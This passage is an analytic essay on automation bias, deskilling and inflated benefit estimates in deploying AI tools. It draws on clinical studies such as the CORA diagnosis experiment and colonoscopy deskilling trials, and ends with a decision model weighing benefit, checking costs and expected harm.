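CORA helped the doctors nearly five times as often as it hurt them. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. If every answer matters equally, a clinic should accept that tradeoff. CORA would do more harm than good only if abandoning a right answer did, on average, about five times as much harm as correcting a wrong one prevented.

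The abandoned answers are still worth counting separately, because a colleague is less likely to question a diagnosis when the AI's answer matches the doctor's and there is a source to cite. The same AI error can also mislead every doctor who asks a similar question, whereas doctors working without AI tend to make different mistakes from one another.

The balance depends on how often the AI is wrong. The next table estimates the balance at other error rates, assuming the doctors would respond to right and wrong advice as they did in the study.

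| Share of AI answers that are wrong | Wrong answers corrected per 1,000 | Right answers abandoned per 1,000 | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 162 | 18 | +144 |
| 12.5% (as observed) | 149 | 31 | +118 |
| 25% | 128 | 53 | +75 |
| 35% | 111 | 71 | +40 |
| 50% | 85 | 97 | −12 |

The average gain in accuracy disappears only when the AI is wrong about 47% of the time. As the AI's error rate rises from 5% to 25%, the number of right answers that doctors abandon nearly triples, but a manager who looks only at average accuracy would see a clear benefit throughout that range.

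The error rate might well be higher than 12.5% in ordinary use, because Chanda and colleagues chose only from questions for which CORA's search had found enough material. Those were fewer than half of the original set.

The study can't show how much of the improvement came from the AI. Every doctor answered alone first and with CORA second, so some may have corrected themselves because they had a second chance. Nobody corrected a wrong answer when the AI was also wrong, which suggests that the second chance alone had little effect, although those questions may have been harder.

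### When a source seems to support the answer

Developers often add sources to an AI's answers so that users can check the answers. In the CORA study, the sources helped doctors recognise good advice but also made bad advice more convincing.

| | No passage seemed to support the AI | At least one passage seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor was wrong, AI was right: doctor adopted the AI's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |
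| Doctor was right, AI was wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

The doctors had good reason to trust answers that came with support. On the questions that three doctors rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them thought a passage supported its answer, and 65.8% otherwise. But a passage can be about the right disease or drug without showing that the answer is correct.

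A developer could therefore improve a tool's average results while making its mistakes more dangerous. Suppose a better search found a passage that seemed to support each of CORA's answers, but CORA was wrong as often as before. If doctors responded as they did to such passages in the study, they would correct 179 wrong answers per 1,000 instead of 149, but abandon 51 right answers instead of 31. Their accuracy would still rise by about one point, to 83.6%.

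This calculation assumes that the passages caused the difference in the doctors' behaviour, which the study could not establish because the researchers did not randomly assign good and bad sources. Wrong answers with apparent support may have come up on harder questions, where doctors were already less sure of themselves. The key comparison also rests on only 48 decisions, although the confidence intervals for the two rates of resistance (79% to 100% without apparent support, 17% to 53% with it) are far apart.

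In one respect, the doctors had better conditions for checking than they would at work, because the software highlighted relevant sentences and they had to judge each passage before continuing. On a busy ward, a doctor may see that an answer has a source without ever opening it.

### Misleading predictions in intensive care

Wrong advice does the most damage on cases that people would have handled well alone, as happened in the intensive-care experiment that Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods ran with nursing students and nurses.

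In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), participants rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. They did well if they gave emergency patients high ratings and the others low ones. If unaided nurses rated emergencies three points higher than other patients on average, a 60% improvement in performance, roughly the effect of the best AI predictions, would widen that gap to 4.8 points. A 100% decline, roughly the effect of the most misleading predictions, would eliminate the gap. With a 120% decline, nurses would be more concerned about the stable patients than about the emergencies.

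Participants always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the AI's predicted chance of an emergency, notes highlighting relevant data, both or neither. The notes did little to protect them from a wrong prediction, even when the highlighted data did not support it. Rayo said the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away".

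The nurses followed the AI's predictions even on some cases that it struggled with and that unaided nurses found easy. Those cases had made the nurses and the AI seem complementary when judged separately. AI Frontiers reports that the participants could not reliably tell when the AI was wrong, and that follow-up analyses did not point to laziness.

Suppose a warning tool improves nurses' judgements by 60% in three-quarters of cases and worsens them by 110% in the rest. On average, judgements still improve by 17.5%, although the tool reverses the nurses' priorities in one case out of four. The real proportion of such cases would depend on the tool. The experiment doesn't show how often a typical tool would mislead a nurse, because the researchers chose cases to cover good, mediocre and poor predictions. Most participants were undergraduates, and experienced nurses might be better at resisting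 poor predictions.

### Why some studies found little harm

Rates of harm look much lower in two studies of pathologists, doctors who diagnose disease from tissue samples. Both studies used image-reading AI rather than language models.

In the larger study, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists diagnosed 658 lung cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. Their accuracy was 83.2% without AI and 91.7% with it. In 32 of 5,264 comparisons (0.6%), a pathologist was right without AI but wrong with it. The pathologist had adopted the AI's error in only 12 of those. The AI was right in at least 19 of the other 20, so they probably reflect ordinary inconsistency between two readings of the same case.

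This is weak evidence that the pathologists were good at catching the AI's mistakes, because the AI made only 120. The pathologists' final diagnosis was right in 26 of those cases (22%) and matched the AI's error in 93. They did worse on this measure than the doctors who used CORA.

The share of decisions in which bad AI advice turns a right answer into a wrong one is the product of three rates: how often the AI is wrong, how often the person would have been right without it in those cases, and how often a person who would have been right goes wrong with it.

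| | CORA study | Lung pathology study |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 12.5% of decisions | 2.3% of decisions |
| Doctor right without AI in those cases | 52% | at most 33% |
| Of those, doctor wrong with AI | 35% | at least 31% |
| Right answers lost to bad advice | 2.3% of decisions | 0.2% of decisions |

The loss was about ten times as large in the CORA study as in the lung study. The AI in the CORA study had a higher error rate, which accounts for a factor of more than five. Most of the rest arises because the lung AI tended to fail on cases that the pathologists also got wrong on their own. In 81 of the 93 cases where they made the same error as the AI, their unaided diagnosis had also been wrong. There is little sign that the pathologists were more vigilant than the participants in the CORA study.

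A hospital that adopts a tool because of the 0.6% figure is therefore relying mainly on the AI's accuracy. If the AI errs more often there because the scanners or patients are different, the pathologists may not catch the extra errors.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, studied a less accurate AI. They asked 28 pathology professionals, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the participants repeated the task with AI. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, partly because many of the test images came from a different set than its training images.

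The average error in the estimates fell from about 14 percentage points to 12. But doctors use these estimates to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour for a genetic test, and the researchers used 25% as the threshold. Participants followed the AI from the correct side of that threshold to the wrong side in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), more often than they followed it from the wrong side to the correct one (29).

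Some of those 38 judgements might have changed without AI, since people rarely give the same estimate twice. The experiment had no group that repeated the task unaided.

Half of the assessments had a ten-second limit. Participants changed right judgements to wrong ones equally often with and without the limit, but under time pressure the wrong estimates were further from the truth (28 points rather than 19), and participants moved closer to the AI's figure in general. More experienced participants relied on the AI less. AI Frontiers, by contrast, reports that neither experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. Experience may help more when people judge the kind of image they see every day.

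### Helping people to disagree

Showing people how an AI reached its answer helps them catch its mistakes only if the explanation looks worse when the answer is wrong. A presentation hosted by NASA argues that more automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails, and that transparency can reduce the problems without losing the benefits. The experiments with clinicians are less encouraging, because explanations did little in the studies by Jabbour and by Morey, and apparent support made CORA's errors more persuasive.

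Designers can also ask people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, suggests this as a safeguard, and Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which even doctors deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion first. But the doctors who used CORA had all committed to an answer first, and they still abandoned 17 of 48 correct answers when the AI was wrong.

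A hospital that chooses the workflow with the best average score may also be choosing the one that leaves doctors least able to catch the AI's mistakes. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who saw GPT-4's analysis before answering scored slightly higher than those who answered first. If the AI is better than the doctor, deferring to it raises the average score.

A third approach is for the AI to withhold its advice when it is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduced the harm but increased false negatives, in which people miss something that is there. People may take the lack of advice as a sign that nothing is wrong, which would replace some errors of commission with errors of omission.

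### Counting the same minutes twice

People making a business case for AI can claim that the tool saves time and that it is safe because a person checks its work. Each claim may be true for some amount of checking, but the time saving depends on much lighter checking than the safety claim requires.

The benefits office that used a model to summarise medical evidence saved $12 per summary. Serious errors affected 2% of summaries and cost $1,000 each when missed. The office's check cost $4 per summary and missed half of these errors. Suppose a quick glance would cost $1 and miss 80% of them, and a thorough check would cost $10 and miss 10%.

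| | Checking | Share of errors missed | Expected cost of missed errors | Net benefit per summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick glance | $1 | 80% | $16 | −$5 |
| Moderate check | $4 | 50% | $10 | −$2 |
| Thorough check | $10 | 10% | $2 | $0 |
| Business case | $1 | 10% | $2 | +$9 |

The business case assumes that checking a summary costs as little as a quick glance but is as safe as a thorough check. On that assumption, the benefit is $9 per summary, but none of the three real options produces any benefit. The mistake is easy to make when one department estimates the time saved and another writes the safety assessment.

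A trial can avoid this problem by measuring time and accuracy together. In the lung pathology study, the median time per diagnosis fell by 18.3% while accuracy rose, so the pathologists gained both benefits with the amount of checking they actually did. The risk arises when a hospital uses such results to justify removing other checks.

Guo and colleagues propose a change of this kind for frozen sections, samples that pathologists examine during an operation to guide the surgeon. If the AI is confident that a sample is cancerous, the case would skip its usual second review, although the first pathologist would still sign the diagnosis. In a study of 271 samples, 83% would have skipped the second review, and the AI was right about 99.1% of those. The researchers estimate that this would save one hospital about 1,350 second reviews a year.

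At that accuracy, the AI would be wrong in about 12 of the 1,350 cases. If the first pathologist caught its errors as rarely as the pathologists in the trial did, nine or ten would get through. The true number could be lower, because pathologists may catch this kind of error more often. It could also be higher, because the researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same samples they used to measure the AI's accuracy. The second reviewers might also have missed some of the errors. The hospital might reasonably accept the risk to give pathologists more time for difficult cases, but it should not assume that the first pathologist will catch nearly all the AI's errors.

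Less human checking is sometimes the right choice. Medical Economics describes research in which results got worse when a person was added to check an AI that outperformed people. CORA alone would also have made fewer errors than the doctors who used it. An organisation that drops human checks for this reason has to justify the decision with the AI's error rate in the setting where the organisation uses it, and can't also cite human oversight as the safeguard.

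An organisation can also concentrate its checking where errors are most likely. In the CORA study, three doctors rated 192 questions, and 38 of these had no passage that most of the doctors considered supportive. Those 38 contained 13 of the AI's 24 errors, so a clinic that closely checked only that fifth of the answers could have found more than half of the mistakes. The clinic would first have needed to identify those answers, which the doctors did by reading the passages for every question. The other 11 errors came with sources that seemed to support them.

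## Does using AI erode the skills needed to check it?

People who catch an AI's mistake usually know the right answer already. When CORA was wrong, the doctors using it still reached the right answer in 31 of the 48 cases where they had been right on their own, and in none of the others. Suppose a year of using the tool reduced the 48 to 36. If the doctors kept their right answers as often as before, they would finish with the right answer in only about 23 cases, even though they trusted the AI no more than they used to.

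An experienced doctor who stops practising a task may get worse at it, and a trainee who always uses AI for the task may never become good at it. So far, the evidence that AI can hinder learning is stronger than the evidence that it erodes existing skills.

### Experienced doctors in Poland

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Image-reading AI, which is not a language model, can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

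Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The doctors averaged 28 years of experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

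| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, on days without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, on days with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 10.5). It fell at all four centres, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The study was observational, however, and AI wasn't the only thing that changed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The researchers adjusted for these two differences but couldn't adjust for any they didn't record.

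Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, an appraisal for the American College of Gastroenterology, notes that the study also lacks data on how long doctors spent looking at the bowel. Doctors at busier clinics may have looked less carefully. In that case, detection should have fallen on days with AI too, and it was lower on those days than before the AI arrived. But deskilling could produce the same pattern if the AI made up for only part of the lost skill, so the figures are consistent with both explanations.

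The decline was also steepest at the two centres that started with the highest rates, which could partly be regression to the mean. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after), though they were too rare for a precise comparison.

Three months is a short time to lose an ability built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated and focused when they work without it. If so, the doctors in the study could still find adenomas but were searching less carefully, and they might recover quickly once the AI was gone.

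### Studies that found no decline

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial of what happens after doctors stop using AI. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

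| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse at the end than at the start. Pedersen and colleagues point out that while the researchers were measuring the Polish doctors' unaided work, the doctors were still using AI on other days, so any deskilling may be temporary.

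The trial doesn't rule out deskilling. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%. The AI hadn't improved their results, so they may never have relied on it much. The less experienced doctors started the final phase an average of about 17 months after the first, and ordinary learning over that time could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of these seven doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

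*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) reports that adenoma detection without AI did not decline over three years at a Japanese hospital that installed AI in half of its examination rooms. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring but notes that the study included no beginners and that some of its authors had developed the AI.

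*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same study, points out that doctors working without AI found more large adenomas than those working with it, and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that AI may draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. The researchers matched patients rather than randomising them, so other differences between the groups may have affected the results. But if the letter is right, the adenoma detection rate is a poor surrogate for preventing cancer once doctors use AI. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of AI in cancer detection, notes that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI in colonoscopy reduces cancer cases or deaths.

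*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study. That study is a reason to measure how well doctors perform without AI, but a hospital shouldn't assume that its own doctors' detection rate will fall by a fifth.

### Programmers learning something new

Randomised experiments on learning are easier to run, because researchers can start with people who don't yet have the skill. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. The participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half had access to an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

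The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, which Shen and Tamkin report as a gap of 17%, or two grades, and was not significantly faster. The largest gap was in debugging, or finding and explaining errors in code. The programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to solve them alone, which probably taught them to debug. Debugging is also the skill a programmer needs most when checking an AI's code.

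Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted the participants by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly find or fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
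| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

Participants who used the assistant to understand the code scored about as well as people usually do without AI, or better. But these groups were tiny, and participants chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked for explanations may already have been more curious or more able, so an employer can't assume that telling everyone to ask questions would close the gap.

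The quiz came right after a short exercise, so the experiment doesn't show what programmers would know after months on a job. The experiment also tested only a chatbot. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with agents that do the work on their own, because users no longer have to think about what to ask. Such agents have since become common.

### Students and medical trainees

Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, randomly assigned 120 business students at a Brazilian university to prepare a ten-minute presentation about AI with or without ChatGPT. In a surprise test 45 days later of what they remembered, the ChatGPT group answered 57.5% of the questions correctly and the other group 68.5%.

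Only 85 of the 120 students took the test, although similar numbers were missing from the two groups. Barcaui did not check whether the second group had avoided AI, and if some of them had used it, the true difference may be larger. Each student had prepared one topic but the test covered all the topics, so it did not measure only what students remembered from their own work. The students also took no test straight after the presentations, so those with ChatGPT may have learned less rather than forgotten more.

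The ChatGPT group also spent less time preparing, 3.2 hours compared with 5.8. After Barcaui adjusted for study time, the gap shrank from 11 percentage points to 6.5. Much of the harm may therefore come from students studying less, which a teacher could prevent by setting more work.

Two small trials with medical trainees suggest that the design of the training matters. In *ChatGPT-4o with faculty guidance outperforms AI-only and traditional learning in ultrasonography training*, 45 trainee doctors in China studied for an hour a day. Those who used ChatGPT and met a senior doctor each week to correct its answers did better than those who used ChatGPT alone or textbooks. The senior doctor's teaching may explain much of the advantage, because the textbook group had no weekly meetings.

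In *Curriculum-Aligned Conversational AI to Support Pathology Self-Directed Learning in Preclinical Medical Students*, 44 students prepared for group discussions with and without a chatbot built around their course. They did better in the discussions when they had used the chatbot, but a later test showed no significant difference in what they remembered. A medical school that looked only at the discussions would have expected a lasting gain that the trial did not show. Sixteen of the 26 students who commented also said the chatbot made preparation take longer.

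### Does it matter if the tool is always there?

If doctors with AI do better than doctors ever did without it, their unaided skill may seem irrelevant, just as few people worry that calculators have made them worse at long division. The Science Media Centre published expert reactions to the Polish study, one of which sums up this argument as "who cares if more cancer is identified".

This assumes that a less skilled doctor with AI does better than a skilled doctor without it. In Poland, the detection rate was 25.3% with AI, compared with 28.4% before doctors started using it. The adjusted difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that patients were better off.

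Outages are a weaker objection than they seem if doctors who lose unaided skill still perform as well with AI. Suppose skilled doctors find adenomas in 28% of colonoscopies without AI and 32% with it, and that after losing skill they find them in only 22% without AI but still 32% with it. The hospital then finds adenomas in more colonoscopies than if it had never adopted AI, as long as the AI works in more than 60% of them. A hospital can also postpone most colonoscopies until the system is running again. Emergency departments have much more reason to preserve unaided skills, because they can't postpone treating a patient with a severe infection.

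The tool's own mistakes are a bigger problem because they come without warning. Some are easy to catch without the lost skill. If the AI marks a harmless growth as suspicious and the doctor removes it, a laboratory can identify it as harmless. But if the AI misses an adenoma, only a doctor who is still searching carefully will find it.

In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who hand one task to AI may put more effort into others, such as inspecting parts of the bowel that are hard to see. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is missing, faulty or misleading. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off. This is sensible, but an estimate of the tool's benefit should deduct any extra errors made or time spent during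 that practice.

Deskilling matters least when an organisation could safely use the tool without checking its output. The benefits office saved $12 on each summary of medical evidence and lost $1,000 for each serious error it missed. If the model makes serious errors in 0.5% of summaries, the office gains $7 per summary without checking, compared with $5.50 when staff check each one, so it could let most caseworkers lose the skill. At an error rate of 2%, the office would lose $8 per unchecked summary and would need people who can spot mistakes.

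Better models will bring more tasks below that kind of threshold. But the office has to know that the error rate is 0.5%, and that it stays there when the model or the claims change. So someone must be able to judge a sample of summaries independently. A few experts may be enough, but an office whose trainees have all learned with AI may struggle to replace them when they leave.

### How lost skill distorts the benefit estimate

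Most trials of AI tools are short and involve people who learned their jobs without AI. They measure what the tool adds to existing skills, but not what happens when those skills fade or new staff never develop them. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a similar gap in the data that companies and researchers collect about AI adoption. Those data show much more about how people use their skills than about how they acquire them. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale.

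Shen and Tamkin's experiment shows how easily a company could miss the harm to its programmers' skills. All 26 programmers with AI finished both tasks, compared with 22 of the 26 without it. If the researchers had skipped the quiz, they would have seen only a difference in favour of AI.

A trial run years after a tool is adopted can overstate its benefit, because it compares the tool with people whose unaided skill may have declined. After the Polish centres adopted AI, detection on days with AI was 2.9 percentage points higher than on days without it, but 3.1 points lower than before adoption.

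Budzyń and colleagues suggest that erosion of skill may partly explain why AI has looked so useful in randomised trials of colonoscopy. Zhou replies that this depends on whether the doctors in the comparison groups had already been using AI, which varies from trial to trial. Erosion of skill can't explain the gain among the less experienced Norwegian doctors, because the researchers measured their baseline performance before they used the AI.

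Suppose that two years after the benefits office adopted the model that recommends decisions, its caseworkers have lost some of their skill, and the office now runs a randomised trial. The table shows correct decisions per 1,000 claims.

| | Caseworkers alone | Caseworkers with the model | Difference a trial would find |
|---|---|---|---|
| At adoption | 900 | 915 | +15 |
| Two years later | 870 | 905 | +35 |

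The measured gain has more than doubled, although the office now makes ten fewer correct decisions with the model than it did at first. If the caseworkers would have stayed at 900 correct decisions had they never used the model, its real contribution has fallen from 15 extra correct decisions to five. They could also have spent the time they use to check the model on second reviews, which would have brought them to 910. Compared with that, the office made five more correct decisions with the model at first and now makes five fewer.

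The trial correctly measures what the office would lose by switching the model off now. It would make 35 fewer correct decisions per 1,000 claims, at least until the caseworkers regained their skill. The office may therefore be right to keep a model that it should not have adopted. But a second office whose staff have never used the model should not expect to gain 35 correct decisions per 1,000 claims by adopting it.

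The second office would need results from people who still work without AI, and such people are becoming harder to find. Some of METR's programmers refused to give up AI for half of their tasks. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, 25% to 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and in the second study they did so despite a warning.

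## How does an inflated benefit estimate change a deployment decision?

An overestimated benefit does damage only if it changes the decision. A simple model shows when that happens.

### The decision model

An organisation should deploy a tool if

$$B - C - E[H] > 0$$

where *B* is the benefit over the tool's useful life compared with not having it, *C* is the cost of running it and checking its output, and *E[H]* is the expected harm, which is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability.

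Suppose a hospital is considering a language model that drafts discharge instructions. All amounts, including the value placed on harm to patients, are in thousands of dollars over the tool's useful life. Running and checking the tool costs 10. Nobody has measured how often its drafts omit warnings about dangerous drug combinations. The hospital's doctors think there is a 70% chance that these omissions are rare and the total harm is 5, and a 30% chance that they are common and the total harm is 150. The expected harm is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 150 = 48.5.

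The vendor claims a benefit of 100. If the hospital believes this, deploying now looks worth 100 − 10 − 48.5 = 41.5.

The hospital could first run a test that would reveal the true level of harm. The test would take up 40% of the tool's useful life, because developers replace models quickly. If the harm were small, the hospital would use the tool for the remaining 60% of its life and gain 0.6 × (100 − 10 − 5) = 51. If the harm were large, it would drop the tool and gain nothing. Testing first is therefore worth 0.7 × 51 = 35.7, which is less than 41.5, so the hospital skips the test.

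If the true benefit is 30, deploying now is worth −28.5 and testing first is worth 6.3. The hospital therefore chose an option worth 34.8 less on average, even though its arithmetic and its doctors' judgment of the risk were correct.

| Benefit | Deploy now | Test first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −48.5 | 0 | Do without the tool |
| 30 | −28.5 | 6.3 | Test first |
| 80 | 21.5 | 27.3 | Test first |
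| 100 | 41.5 | 35.7 | Deploy now |
| 170 | 111.5 | 66.9 | Deploy now |

The best choice changes at a benefit of 15 and again at 90. An inflated estimate that doesn't cross either threshold doesn't change the decision. If the true benefit is 40 and the vendor claims 80, the hospital tests the tool either way. If the true benefit is 100 and the vendor claims 150, the hospital rightly deploys it at once. A small exaggeration that crosses a threshold does little harm. If the true benefit is 85 and the vendor claims 95, the hospital wrongly skips the test but loses only 2.9.

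### What a test is worth

The value of information is how much an organisation can expect a test to improve its decision. Assuming that the test is free and gives its result immediately separates this value from what is lost by waiting.

At a benefit of 100, the hospital would deploy the tool without a test. The test has a 30% chance of preventing a loss of 60, so the test is worth 18. At a benefit of 30, the hospital would not deploy the tool without a test. The test has a 70% chance of showing that the hospital could safely gain 15 by deploying the tool, so the test is worth 10.5.

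| Benefit | Value of an immediate test | Cost of waiting for a real one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10.5 | 4.2 | +6.3 |
| 60 | 30.0 | 12.6 | +17.4 |
| 100 | 18.0 | 23.8 | −5.8 |
| 160 | 0 | 40.6 | −40.6 |

The information from the test is worth more if the benefit is 100 than if it is 30. A hospital that believes the vendor still skips the test, because the loss from waiting seems to be 23.8 when the actual loss is 4.2.

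A test is most valuable when the hospital would otherwise find it hard to decide, which in this example is at a benefit of about 60. Above that, a larger claimed benefit makes the test look less useful and the delay look like a greater loss. If the claimed benefit is above 160, the tool looks worth having even if the severe harm is certain. No test result could then change the decision, so even a free and immediate test looks worthless.

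A hospital that believes such a claim may also ignore warnings after it deploys the tool. If its doctors report that the drafts often leave out dangerous drug combinations, the harm of 150 will still seem acceptable. If the true benefit is 30, the hospital would be losing 130.

Moderate doubt about the vendor's estimate is enough for the hospital to avoid this mistake. Suppose it thinks benefits of 100 and 30 are equally likely. The average is 65, so deploying now looks worth 6.5 and testing first looks worth 21.

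### The optimizer's curse

A benefit estimate can be too high even if nobody exaggerated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated benefit should expect disappointment on average, even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero. The chosen option usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because its estimate happens to be too high.

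The winning option has the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, while its true value is no higher. Its error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the truly best option's error. Since the truly best option's error averages zero, the winning option's estimate is on average at least as high as its true value.

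The disappointment grows with the number of options. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for options that all have the same true value, with independent errors that follow a bell curve. The winner's estimate is too high by 0.56 standard deviations on average with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. (The standard deviation measures the typical size of an error.)

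Suppose the hospital compares ten products, each truly worth 30, and the standard deviation of the errors is 45. The best-looking product will appear worth about 99 on average (30 + 1.54 × 45). The hospital would deploy it without a test, just as it would if a vendor had invented a figure of 100. Errors this large are realistic for small studies. For example, METR's confidence interval for new programmers in late 2025 implies a standard deviation also about one and a half times the estimated time saving.

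The curse is weaker when the products differ in true value, because the best product is then chosen more often on merit. With three products whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the best one is chosen 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations. The original article gave the average disappointment as 0.22, but Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected it after a consultant found an error in their simulation.

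Errors that all the estimates share also weaken the curse. For example, if every vendor relies on the same study of how long doctors take to write instructions, an error in that study raises or lowers all ten estimates and gives no product an unfair lead. But if every vendor leaves out the time doctors spend checking drafts, all ten estimates are too high, and comparing the products won't reveal the error.

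If the evidence is equally reliable for every product, the one with the highest estimate is still the best choice. A hospital goes wrong only if it treats that estimate as accurate when deciding whether to deploy the product or test it. If the evidence varies in quality, the hospital may also pick the wrong product, because a small pilot is more likely than a large trial to produce a very good result by luck. Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting each estimate towards what one would have expected before seeing the evidence. Ben-Haim objects that people may not know what probabilities to use for this adjustment.

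### Does a large benefit make a risk look smaller?

The decision model treats benefit and harm as separate quantities, but people may not judge them separately. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, proposed that people judge both from their overall feeling about a technology, a shortcut called the affect heuristic. Someone who likes nuclear power, for example, will tend to consider it both useful and safe. If this is right, an inflated benefit estimate also lowers the estimate of harm, which distorts the decision further.

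To test the idea, Finucane and colleagues asked 213 American students to rate the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. Each student then read a short text about each technology and rated the technologies again. Each text described either the risk or the benefit as high or low, and didn't mention the other. For example, a text about nuclear power's good safety record lowered the technology's average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61. It also raised the average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although it didn't mention benefits.

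The texts changed the rating they were meant to change in only half of the cases. In those cases, the other rating moved in the predicted direction 45% of the time, moved in the opposite direction 23% of the time and otherwise stayed the same.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, published their plan and then repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The table shows the average change in the rating that the participants' text did not mention.

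| What the text said | Rating it did not mention | Change (ten-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| The benefit is high | Risk | −0.62 |
| The benefit is low | Risk | −0.14 |
| The risk is high | Benefit | −1.01 |
| The risk is low | Benefit | +0.74 |

People who read about a large benefit judged the risk to be lower, as Finucane and colleagues had predicted. But people who read that the benefit was small did not judge the risk to be higher. If the same is true of AI, a hospital that learns that a vendor exaggerated the benefit may not reconsider its view of the risk unless someone asks it to. Nobody has tested this, and participants in these experiments never received a claim that the researchers later corrected.

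Even a modest drop in perceived risk could change the decision. Suppose the vendor's claim leads the hospital's doctors to put the chance of severe harm at 20% instead of 30%. The minimum benefit needed to make immediate deployment look better than testing then falls from 90 to about 71. If the vendor claims a benefit of 80, the hospital now deploys immediately instead of testing first. The drop from 30% to 20% is hypothetical, since a change of 0.62 on a rating scale can't be converted into a probability.

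Time pressure may strengthen the effect. In another experiment by Finucane and colleagues, 54 Australian students rated 23 items, such as pesticides and air travel, either at their own pace or in about five seconds per rating. For a typical item, the correlation between judged risk and judged benefit was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. A correlation of −1 would mean the two ratings always moved in opposite directions. When the researchers instead calculated a correlation for each student, the difference between the groups was smaller and could more easily have been due to chance.

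These experiments differ from a hospital's decision because the participants gave quick opinions about familiar technologies, had no responsibility for the result and did not consider AI. Efendic and colleagues also point out that neither study showed that feelings cause the effect. Some people may understand "risky" as "bad" and so lower their risk rating whenever they hear something good about a technology. A committee that estimates the probability and size of each harm would be less prone to this confusion than people rating "risk" in general.

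### Learning about harm as adoption spreads

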